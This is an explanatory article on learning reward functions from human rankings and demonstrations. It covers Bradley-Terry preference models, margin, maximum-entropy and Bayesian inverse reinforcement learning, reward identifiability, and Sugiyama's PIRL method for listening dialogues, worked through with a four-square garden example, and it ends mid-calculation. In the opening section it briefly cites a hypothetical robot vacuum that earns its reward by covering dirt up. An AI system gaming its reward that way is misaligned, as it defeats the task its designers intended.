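# Learning a reward function from rankings: preference-based inverse reinforcement learning

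## What does it mean to learn a reward from rankings?

Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from people's judgments about which behaviour is better. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation an agent enters or each step it takes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes this rule, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

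The reward function is often missing because people can recognise a good result more easily than they can put it into numbers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be computed from its sensor readings, and nobody knows quite how. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had the same problem with counselling dialogues, which have no clear final goal that a designer could reward. A rough substitute can reward the wrong behaviour. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no more dirt, and so can earn the reward by covering the dirt up.

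### A garden with four squares

The standard description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

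A robot moves around a garden divided into a two-by-two grid. It starts in A, the top-left square. B, to the right of A, is a dry path. C, below A, is mud. D, in the opposite corner, is the door. The robot can move to a neighbouring square but not diagonally, and each episode lasts exactly two moves. It gets a reward of 1 for entering B, −1 for entering C, 2 for entering D, and −1 for returning to A.

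A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one whole episode, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. This garden allows only four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → D | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| A → C → D | −1 + 2 | 1 |
| A → B → A | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| A → C → A | −1 − 1 | −2 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the second reward would shrink by a tenth, reducing the best trajectory's return from 3 to 2.8. Methods that learn from judgments about trajectories generally omit discounting because, according to Wirth and colleagues, the judge should not have to think about decay.

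A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, either for certain or with some probability. The best policy here is "right from A, then down from B", which has a return of 3. A policy that tosses a coin at A and then heads for the door has an expected return of 2. A segment is a shorter stretch of a trajectory, such as the single move from C to D.

If we delete the two columns of numbers, the squares and the moves remain, but the robot has no information that mud is bad or that the door is worth reaching. The inverse problem is to find numbers to refill the columns, which need not be the original ones. Wirth and colleagues consider it enough to find a reward with the same best policy as the true one. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then work out that policy.

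### Actions and judgments as evidence

One way to get evidence about the reward is to have a person demonstrate, for example by driving the robot from A to B to D. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acted well under some reward, and looks for a reward under which those choices are the best or nearly the best.

Another way to learn a reward function is to show a person trajectories and ask which is better, so she doesn't have to operate the controls. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes both problems as learning a reward function, one from demonstrations and the other from preferences over pairs of segments.

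Wirth and Fürnkranz point out in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a demonstration can be read as an implicit preference for the demonstrated solution over all others. In the garden, driving A → B → D therefore amounts to preferring that trajectory to each of the other three. The demonstration doesn't show how those three compare with each other, but a judge can compare them. If she prefers A → C → D to A → B → A, we learn that reaching the door through mud is better than staying clean and not reaching it, which no number of perfect demonstrations would have shown.

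In inverse reinforcement learning, the person supplies all the trajectories. A preference-based method can generate its own and have the person rank them, so the person can judge behaviour that nobody has demonstrated. Not all such methods do this, and Sugiyama's started from a fixed collection of recorded conversations between people.

Wirth and colleagues distinguish preferences between actions in the same state, between states, and between trajectories. Comparing actions is hard for the judge, who has to foresee where each one leads. Comparing whole trajectories is easiest, because she can see the outcome, and it is the most common arrangement. But the algorithm must then work out which steps led to the preference. This is called the temporal credit assignment problem. If the judge prefers A → B → D to A → C → D, the reason must be the path or the mud, because both trajectories end at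 the door. If she prefers A → B → D to A → C → A, she may have disliked the mud, liked the door, or objected to the robot returning to where it started, and only further comparisons can show which.

### Ratings, preferences and rankings

Judgments come in several forms. A rating is a score for one trajectory on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. A preference is a choice of the better of two trajectories. A ranking is an ordering of several from worst to best.

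Ratings can always be turned into a ranking, perhaps with ties, and a ranking into preferences, but the reverse does not work. If one judge gives the four garden trajectories 7, 5, 4 and 1 and another gives them 7, 6, 5 and 4, they produce the same ranking, so the scores cannot be recovered from it.

A method may collect numerical scores and keep only their order because people use the numbers differently. Sugiyama and colleagues describe a harsh rater who gives a dialogue 3 where a lenient one gives it 6, although the two agree on which dialogues are better. A single rater's scores can also drift. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) attributes part of the advantage of relative judgments to memory, since a judge has to keep an absolute scale in her head, where it may shift as she goes along. Christiano and colleagues also found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than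 consistent scores, especially on simulated robots. Keeping only the order still assumes that people's rankings stay the same while their scores vary. Sugiyama and colleagues expected this to hold, but it could fail for judges who want different things from a conversation.

A judge may also decline to choose. Wirth and Fürnkranz distinguish indifference, where both trajectories are equally good, from incomparability, where neither counts as better than or equal to the other. A reward function can express indifference by giving both trajectories the same return, but it cannot express incomparability, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Learning a single reward therefore assumes that the judge could, in principle, rank all the trajectories, with ties allowed.

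A strict ranking of n trajectories contains n(n − 1)/2 preferences, because each trajectory pairs with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. The four garden trajectories give 6 pairs, ten trajectories give 45, and a hundred give 4,950. Ties reduce the number. Sugiyama and colleagues trained on 149,515 pairs from 700 dialogue sequences, rather than the 244,650 a strict ranking would have given, because they used only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points. The 700 included randomly generated sequences, which the researchers added for variety and gave the lowest rating.

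These totals somewhat overstate how much information the rankings provide. In the ranking of four, the three comparisons between neighbours imply the other three, so the six pairs are not independent. If the judge misplaces one trajectory, several pairs can be wrong at once.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Judges make mistakes and contradict themselves, so a method that insisted on satisfying every preference would often find no reward at all. The usual remedy is to treat each preference as a matter of probability. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the Bradley-Terry model the prevalent approach. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way of estimating scores from paired comparisons. For two trajectories with returns R(τ₁) and R(τ₂), the probability that the judge prefers the first is

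$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

In the garden, A → B → D has a return of 3 and A → C → D has a return of 1. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ is about 2.7, the probability that the judge picks the clean route, A → B → D, is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. The probability of picking the route with the higher return is 0.73 for returns of 1 and 0, and above 0.99 for returns of 3 and −2. If the returns are equal, each route has a probability of exactly one half. Under this model, mistakes are therefore most likely when the returns are close.

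Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Here too, only the difference between returns matters, so adding 10 to every return doesn't change the probability. Doubling every reward widens the gap between the two routes to the door from 2 to 4, which raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98. The size of the rewards therefore also measures how decisive the judge is.

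The preferences are known and the returns are not, so the algorithm learns a reward function by adjusting it until the formula makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice. If the current reward function predicts a choice with probability 0.88 and the judge agrees, the loss for that pair is 0.13. If she chose the mud, the loss is 2.13, and the algorithm adjusts the reward function more strongly. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) still gives the formula in the same form for fragments of trajectories.

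Other choices are possible. Sugiyama's method checked only whether the learned reward put each pair in the right order, and made no allowance for pairs that were nearly tied. Some statistical models assign a probability to a whole ordering without splitting it into pairs.

### A field with too many names

PIRL, short for preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning, is the narrowest of the names in use. It refers to one algorithm, which Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami presented in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (Interspeech 2012). Later writers use a similar name, "preference-based IRL", for a category of methods. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Brown, Goo and colleagues apply it to Sugiyama's work and a 2016 method by Wirth, and consider their own method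 a form of it. *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking* (2020) also uses the phrase for Sugiyama's work.

Preference-based reinforcement learning is broader than preference-based inverse reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. The survey by Wirth and colleagues includes methods that adjust the policy directly, methods that predict which action a judge would prefer, and methods that estimate a numerical utility. Only the methods that estimate a utility can yield a reward function, and some of these score whole trajectories without assigning rewards to single steps.

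Most people now first meet this kind of learning under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because developers of large language models use that name. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, RLHF began as another term for learning from relative judgments and now also covers corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language. They admit that usage overlaps and sometimes conflicts. Christiano and colleagues used the word "preferences" in their 2017 paper, which many cite as a founding work of RLHF.

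Older titles can also mislead. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. They infer an agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, without asking anyone for comparisons.

Researchers disagree about whether learning a reward from judgments should be called "inverse" reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rejects the term for RLHF because RLHF does not aim to rationalise observed behaviour. Instead, the analyst learns a reward from judgments and then solves the resulting decision process. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review the same techniques as inverse reinforcement learning, but their table of problem settings lists Christiano's method under preference-based reinforcement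 learning and reserves "inverse" for data on behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates the two by their data. The economics survey's objection is fair as a point about the history of the term. But the first of its two stages still infers, from a person's choices, an unseen reward that would explain them, which is an inverse problem in the ordinary sense whether those choices are actions or judgments.

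Grouping Sugiyama with Christiano under one name is therefore a retrospective decision. Christiano and colleagues cite Sugiyama's dialogue paper once, in a list of ten works on learning from ratings or rankings. They took their basic approach from papers of 2012 and 2014 by Riad Akrour and colleagues, and their way of asking for comparisons from Aaron Wilson and colleagues. Wirth and colleagues set Sugiyama and Christiano side by side, in a table of the loss functions that different methods minimise. Both methods infer a reward from how people rank behaviour, but this resemblance is not evidence that one derives from the other. This Sugiyama is Hiroaki Sugiyama of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, not Masashi Sugiyama, who co-wrote *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) with Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues.

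Much of this literature calls the person who gives the preferences an "expert", but this person only has to tell a better attempt from a worse one, whereas an expert who gives demonstrations has to be able to do the task. Sugiyama and colleagues used two annotators who had not taken part in the recorded conversations, and who rated each one by whether they would have felt listened to in the speaker's place. For tasks such as making a simulated robot run, Christiano and colleagues mostly hired contractors and gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, though team members judged a few themselves.

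## How is a reward recovered from demonstrated behaviour?

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, or behaviour-based reward recovery, infers the reward function behind a demonstrator's choices. The programmer supplies the rest of the Markov decision process and either the demonstrator's full policy or a sample of her trajectories.

### Rewards that fit the behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Write Q^π(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it would pay:

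$$Q^{\pi}(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q^{\pi}(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

In the garden, the unknown rewards are *path* for entering B, *mud* for C, *door* for D and *start* for A. The demonstrator's policy is to go right from A, and to the door from either B or C. At both B and C, going to the door must be worth at least as much as turning back, so *door* ≥ *start*. Both routes from A lead to the door, so its reward cancels, leaving *path* ≥ *mud*. We can infer only these two inequalities from the policy.

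The original rewards satisfy both. So do a reward of 5 for the path and 4 for the mud, which makes the mud rewarding, and a reward of zero everywhere. The all-zero reward qualifies in every problem, because all policies then have a return of zero and none can beat the demonstrator's. It is also useless, because it makes every other policy optimal too, as Komanduru and Honorio (2019) point out in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

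For larger problems the test becomes a set of linear inequalities. The value of each state under the policy is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads, or V = R_π + γT_πV. Solving for V and substituting it into the test gives, for every action a,

$$R_{\pi} - R_a + \gamma (T_{\pi} - T_a)(I - \gamma T_{\pi})^{-1} R_{\pi} \ge 0$$

R_π and R_a list the immediate rewards in each state for the demonstrated action and for action a, and T_π and T_a hold the corresponding transition probabilities. The discount factor is γ. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, give the proof and note that infinitely many rewards satisfy the condition. Multiplying a reward that satisfies it by any positive number gives another.

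For some behaviour, no useful reward exists. Komanduru and Honorio find that when rewards depend only on the state, a policy may be strictly optimal for infinitely many rewards, optimal only when tied with other policies, or optimal only for the all-zero reward. In the garden, a demonstrator who goes to the door from B but turns back from C requires *door* ≥ *start* and *start* ≥ *door*, so the two must be equal and the robot has no reason to seek the door. If the programmer has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, a tiny error can turn such a tie into a strict preference or leave no solution, and no finite amount of data rules this out.

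### Choosing one reward

Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward function that most clearly separates the demonstrated policy from the alternatives. Choi and Kim's version maximises the sum of the margins by which the demonstrated action beats each alternative, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. The penalty favours reward functions with many zeros, and a cap on each reward stops the margins from growing without limit.

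In the garden the margins add up to (*path* − *mud*) + 2(*door* − *start*), because the choice between door and start arises at both B and C. Suppose the cap keeps every number between −1 and 1. If λ is below 1, the best answer is 1 for the path and the door, and −1 for the mud and the start. If λ is between 1 and 2, the path and the mud drop to 0, while the door and the start keep their values. Above 2, the all-zero reward returns. The demonstrator did the same thing in all three cases, so the programmer's choice of λ determines whether the recovered reward penalises mud.

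Abbeel and Ng stopped trying to find the true reward. They describe each step by features, which are measurements the programmer chooses in advance, and assume the reward is a weighted sum of them. In the garden, each feature could record whether the robot enters a particular square, and its count would be the number of times the robot does so. Two policies with the same expected feature counts have the same expected return whatever the weights, so a robot that matches the demonstrator's counts does as well as she does under her unknown reward. If the counts nearly match and the weights are bounded, the returns nearly match too.

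One version of their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and sets the weights to the demonstrator's counts minus that policy's. It then finds the best policy under those weights, mixes its counts with the old ones to get as close as possible to the demonstrator's, and repeats the process with the mixed counts. Suppose the demonstrator drives A → B → D and the starting policy is A → C → A. The first weights are 1 for B and D and −1 for A and C. The best policy under these weights is A → B → D, which matches the demonstrator's route, so the algorithm stops.

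If the algorithm starts from A → C → D instead, its first weights are 1 for B, −1 for C and 0 for the other two squares. Under these weights, A → B → D and A → B → A are equally good. If the algorithm picks A → B → D, it has matched the demonstrator and stops, with a reward in which the door is worth nothing. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee only the policy's performance and say that the algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward.

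### Maximum entropy

People do not drive the same way every time. A method that requires the demonstration to beat every alternative by a margin has trouble with that, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it as the reason why researchers moved to probabilistic models. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to model real driving, where the data are noisy and imperfect. They kept the requirement that feature counts match, and among all the probability distributions over trajectories that meet it, they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds least structure beyond the counts. When each action has a certain outcome, this gives a trajectory τ with return R(τ) the probability

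$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}}$$

The Bradley-Terry model has the same form but only two trajectories in the denominator, whereas the sum here covers every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken, including unobserved ones.

Suppose ten demonstrations in the garden consist of eight drives along A → B → D, one along A → C → D and one along A → B → A. On average, the demonstrators entered B and D 0.9 times each, and C and A 0.1 times each. The fit goes as follows:

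1. All rewards start at zero. The four trajectories are then equally probable, so the model expects 0.5 entries into each square.
2. The demonstrators entered B and D 0.4 times more than that, and C and A 0.4 times less. With a step size of 1, the rewards become 0.4 for B and D and −0.4 for C and A.
3. Under these rewards A → B → D has a probability of 0.48, and the model expects 0.69 entries into B and D. The gap is now 0.21, so the next step is smaller.
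4. The process settles at about 1.1 for B and D and −1.1 for C and A. The four trajectories then have probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and the expected counts match the observed ones.

The same procedure maximises the probability of the observed demonstrations. The all-zero reward no longer fits them, because it predicts that both choices are equally likely at every square. The driver's mistakes help determine the size of the reward gap between path and mud. Nine correct choices out of ten at A put the gap at the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2, whereas a perfect driver would have shown only that it isn't negative.

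When actions have uncertain outcomes, the 2008 version includes the environment's randomness in the entropy. Rawat and Rust explain that this biases the method towards risky choices. A 2010 revision by Ziebart and others, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's decisions.

### Bayesian inference

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did not choose a single reward. They start with a prior probability for each possible reward function, and update it using the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. Given a reward, the probability of action a in state s is

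$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^{*}(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q^{*}(s,a')/\sigma}}$$

Q* is the return from taking an action and then acting optimally, and σ is the demonstrator's noise level. She almost always takes the best action when σ is small, and her choices become nearly random as it grows.

Suppose there are two hypotheses about the garden, each with a prior probability of one half. One is the original reward, and the other is the same except that path and mud are both worth 0. With σ = 1, the probability of turning right at A is 0.88 under the original reward and 0.5 under the alternative. Both give the same probabilities at B. After one drive along A → B → D, the original reward has a probability of 0.64, and after three such drives it has 0.85. The alternative is still plausible, because three drivers who didn't care about mud would all turn right one time in eight.

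The prior helps choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, as the margin and the penalty did earlier. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's method picks the most probable reward under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be near zero. A margin method thus also assumes a prior, though its user may not realise it.

The Bayesian and maximum-entropy likelihoods have similar forms but can assign different probabilities to the same trajectory. Suppose a fence blocks the way back from C to A, so that only three trajectories remain, and every reward is zero. Maximum entropy gives each trajectory a probability of one third. The Bayesian model chooses between two options with equal probability at A and at B, so it gives A → C → D a probability of one half and the other two one quarter each. It therefore favours routes with fewer choice points,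 even when their rewards are equal.

### Solving the decision problem over and over

To evaluate a candidate reward, all these methods must work out the behaviour it would produce. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm computes an optimal policy in every iteration. The Bayesian method explores the posterior through a long chain of candidate rewards and needs Q* for each one. The maximum entropy method needs a backward pass through the decision problem to find the policy for the current reward, then a forward pass to find how often that policy visits each state.

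In the garden example, this means summing over four trajectories. Every square has two exits, so twenty moves instead of two would give 1,048,576 trajectories. Dynamic programming avoids listing them, but the usual exact method, policy iteration, requires the transition probabilities and an amount of computation that grows with the cube of the number of states.

Later methods use approximations. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method, represents the reward with a neural network and runs only a few steps of reinforcement learning between reward updates. Adversarial methods train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the robot's, and reward the robot for behaviour that the classifier labels as the demonstrator's. This removes the need to know the transition probabilities. Behaviour-based recovery can now handle very large problems. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps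 system that learned route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. They believe it is the largest published real-world application.

### Errors, hidden reasons and the noise level

Ng and Russell's conditions assume that the demonstrator is exactly optimal. The probabilistic methods allow her to make mistakes, but assume that she makes them less often the more reward they lose, with σ setting how quickly their frequency falls. The value of σ cannot be estimated from the data separately from the size of the rewards. If she chooses the path over the mud nine times out of ten, the difference in reward between them is 2.2 if σ is 1, and 1.1 if σ is 0.5. Most methods fix σ at 1.

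They also differ over what the noise is. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as error. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice (sequences of decisions, such as a worker's job changes) use almost the same equations but assume that people choose perfectly, for reasons the observer can't see. A driver who takes the muddy route may know that the path is flooded. In maximum causal entropy, the randomness comes from a bonus for keeping one's options varied. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that hidden reasons and the entropy bonus produce identical data when their scales match, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two.

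The usual methods also assume that the demonstrator knows the true transition probabilities. If she wrongly thinks that the gate at B is locked, she will go through the mud, and the algorithm will infer that she likes the mud.

### Good and bad demonstrations together

Feature matching and maximum entropy take an unweighted average over the demonstrations, so a clumsy drive counts as much as a skilled one. The table shows what maximum entropy learns in the garden from four sets of demonstrations. Only the differences between rewards matter, because every trajectory enters exactly one of B and C, then exactly one of D and A.

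| Demonstrations | *path* − *mud* | *door* − *start* | Best behaviour under the learned reward | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 A → B → D, 1 A → C → D, 1 A → B → A | 2.2 | 2.2 | A → B → D | 3 |
| 3 A → B → D, 6 A → C → D, 1 A → C → A | −0.8 | 2.2 | A → C → D | 1 |
| 5 A → B → D, 5 A → C → A | 0 | 0 | All four tie | 0.5 on average |
| 3 A → B → D only | No finite value | No finite value | A → B → D | 3 |

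The top row shows that occasional slips do no harm. Rawat and Rust count robustness to imperfect demonstrations among the advantages of maximum causal entropy, and they are right about mistakes of this kind. But when most of the drivers go through the mud, the algorithm assigns mud a higher reward than the path. When half the drives are the best possible and half the worst, they cancel out, and the result is again the all-zero reward. A more flexible reward, with a separate number for each move, would fit this mixture better, but only by making it attractive to turn back from the mud.

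More demonstrations of the same kind don't help a robot outperform its demonstrators. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves guarantees for a close relative of maximum causal entropy that hold even if no available reward would make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. In that case, the learned policy approaches the closest available match to whoever produced the data. If the data came from people of mixed ability, the robot learns to behave like the group as a whole. Methods that use ranked demonstrations try to overcome this limit.

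Another option is to discard the poor demonstrations. The bottom row keeps only the three good drives from the second row, and the robot now takes the clean route. But with no mistakes in the data, widening the gaps in reward always makes the demonstrations slightly more probable, so the fit never converges, and a cap or a prior has to set their size. As with any perfect demonstrations, the data no longer show how the other trajectories compare with each other. The drives also no longer pass through C, so if the reward has a separate number for each move, the data don't show what to do there.

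Discarding demonstrations also makes the learned reward less precise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, a bound on the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Other things being equal, keeping three out of ten makes that bound more than three times as large. Someone also has to judge which drives are good, and that judgment is used to filter the demonstrations instead of to learn the reward directly.

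### What unlimited demonstrations would settle

Even if the demonstrator were a single person with a fixed policy, the noise in her choices had exactly the assumed form, and we could watch her forever, we would know the probability of every action in every state but still not the reward.

The remaining freedom is called potential-based shaping. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

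$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state. The agent collects the potential of a state on entering it and pays it back on leaving. In effect, shaping moves reward from one step to another. It shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the comparison between actions, and with it the policy, stays as it was.

Suppose B has a potential of −3 in the garden, and the other squares and the end of the episode have a potential of 0. With no discounting, the move from A to B then earns −2 instead of 1, the move from B to D earns 5 instead of 2, and the move from B back to A earns 2 instead of −1. The four trajectories still have returns of 3, 1, 0 and −2, so the demonstrator would behave the same way, and a judge comparing whole trajectories could not tell the two rewards apart.

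The two rewards lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. If the robot's battery now lasts for only one move, the robot takes the path under the original reward, because the path earns 1 and the mud earns −1. Under the shaped reward, the path earns −2 and the mud earns −1, so the robot drives into the mud.

Kang's lecture note gives the current form of the theorem. When the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the noise level σ are fixed, two bounded rewards lead to the same noisy policy if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for discrete choice in 2002, and *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved it for inverse reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. The "only if" depends on the noise, because the behaviour of an exactly optimal demonstrator is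 consistent with far more rewards, including the all-zero one. If σ is unknown, the overall scale of the reward cannot be determined either.

A policy contains too few independent numbers to determine the reward uniquely. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward contains |S| × |A| numbers, but the policy contains only |S| × (|A| − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The difference is one number per state, which is exactly what a potential supplies. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the noise level is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities. This reward always reproduces her behaviour perfectly, but only because it records what she did.

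Economists usually fill this gap by assuming a value for the reward of one action in each state. In a classic study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine. Kang describes this as a normalisation that leaves the model free to represent any preferences. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous, because a wrong value still fits the behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. Kang's description is fair if the aim is to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the setting where she was observed, but Rawat and Rust's warning matters more for a robot that has to work somewhere else.

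Cao and colleagues show that watching someone act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can narrow the set of rewards that explain the behaviour. In the best case, the remaining rewards differ only by a constant. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also narrow the set this far, but only if the environment's transitions have the right structure.

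Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the state-only restriction and tries to learn the reward and the potential separately. In one of their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs after training. An agent trained by ordinary adversarial imitation failed completely, while one trained on the separated reward learned to crawl. According to Kang's analysis, the separation is guaranteed only if the reward depends on the state alone, the outcome of every action is certain, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact optimum.

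*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli) belongs to a newer line of work that estimates the whole set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations and leaves the choice among them for later.

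## How did Sugiyama and colleagues learn a reward from rated dialogues?

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats all demonstrations as equally good. Sugiyama and colleagues had recorded conversations that clearly differed in quality, each with ratings. Their algorithm, PIRL, looks for a reward function that ranks the conversations in the same order as the ratings.

### Conversations without a goal

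The conversations came from a project to build a listening agent, a program that chats with people so that they feel heard. Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues (2010), in *Controlling Listening-oriented Dialogue using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, recruited ten listeners and 37 speakers, who typed to each other online for about ten minutes at a time. The speaker chose one of 20 topics, such as food, pets or work, and the listener's job was to make it easy for the speaker to talk. This produced 1,260 dialogues averaging 28 utterances each.

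Two annotators then labelled every sentence with one of 32 dialogue-act tags, which record the sentence's function in the conversation. "What did you have for dinner?" is a question about experience, "I always go out for dinner" is a self-disclosure about habit, and "Aha" is an acknowledgement. The tags leave out the subject matter, so a remark about curry and one about divorce can get the same tag. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

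A listener has no clear goal to reward, so Meguro and colleagues built the agent's reward from ratings. An outside rater scored each dialogue from 1 to 7, based on whether she would have felt heard. The reward for a dialogue state was the average rating expected in that state, and the agent received a bonus for choosing acts that human listeners were likely to choose next. They used only one rater because two people can give the same score but differ in how satisfied they are.

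Sugiyama and colleagues wanted to avoid this dependence on the rater, since scores from a harsh rater and a lenient one can lead to rewards under which different acts are best. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can use ratings only to discard poor dialogues. That works when dialogues are clearly successes or failures, but Sugiyama and colleagues argue that no cutoff works on a continuous scale. The agent learns to imitate merely acceptable dialogues if the researcher keeps them, but if she discards them along with the terrible ones, the learned reward won't reflect the difference between the two.

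### How PIRL works

In PIRL, the speaker's latest tag is the state and the listener's tag is the action. The reward θ(s, s′) depends on the speaker's current tag s and her next tag s′, so 32 tags give 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers to learn. The listener's action affects the reward only by changing what the speaker is likely to do next.

The algorithm starts from an initial reward function and computes the value of each action in each state by looking two steps ahead:

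$$Q^{\theta}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[\theta(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s',a')\,\theta(s',s'')\Big]$$

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the speaker moves from s to s′ after the listener's act a. The first term in the brackets is the reward for the speaker's next reply. The second is the expected reward for the reply after that, discounted by γ, if the listener chooses the best act in between. Sugiyama and colleagues stopped at two steps so that they could differentiate the value with respect to the rewards.

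A dialogue's score is the sum of the values of the acts the listener actually chose:

$$e_i^{\theta} = \sum_{t} Q^{\theta}(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t})$$

The algorithm compares these scores for every pair of dialogues whose ratings differ by at least two points. Sugiyama and colleagues left out closer pairs because a small wobble in the rating could reverse them. For each pair in the wrong order, the algorithm works out how to change the rewards to raise the score of the better-rated dialogue relative to the other:

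$$\frac{\partial L_{ij}}{\partial \theta} \propto o^{*}_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial e_i^{\theta}}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial e_j^{\theta}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

Here o\*ᵢⱼ is 1 if dialogue i has the higher rating and −1 if dialogue j does. The algorithm adds up these changes over the wrongly ordered pairs and passes the total to L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, which updates the reward. The algorithm then recomputes the values and scores, and repeats until the share of correctly ordered pairs stabilises.

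The two-point rule partly defeats the purpose of using only the order. The two garden judges produced the same ranking, but the scores of 7, 5, 4 and 1 give five pairs at least two points apart, while the scores of 7, 6, 5 and 4 give only three. A judge who uses a narrow part of the scale therefore has less influence on the reward, although one who scores everything lower by the same amount does not.

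### One update by hand

Suppose the speaker can only tell a story or reply briefly, and the listener can only ask a question or make a proposal such as "Try it". A question leads to a story with probability 0.8 and a proposal leads to one with probability 0.3, regardless of what the speaker did before. Future rewards are not discounted.

In dialogue X, the speaker tells a story, the listener asks a question, the speaker continues her story, and the listener asks another question. An annotator rates it 6. In dialogue Y, the speaker tells a story, the listener makes a proposal, the speaker replies briefly, and the listener makes another proposal. The annotator rates it 3.

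The initial reward is 1 for every move to a brief reply and 0 for every move to a story. Under this reward, a proposal is always the best next act and earns 0.7 on average. A question therefore has a value of 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, and a proposal has a value of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Dialogue X scores 1.8 and Y scores 2.8, so the initial reward ranks them in the wrong order.

The derivative of a dialogue's score with respect to one reward is the expected number of times that transition occurs in the two-step lookahead. Each question in X leads from story to story with probability 0.8 on the first step. The second step is taken to be a proposal, which adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. X has two questions, so the derivative with respect to the story-to-story reward is 2 × (0.8 + 0.24) = 2.08.

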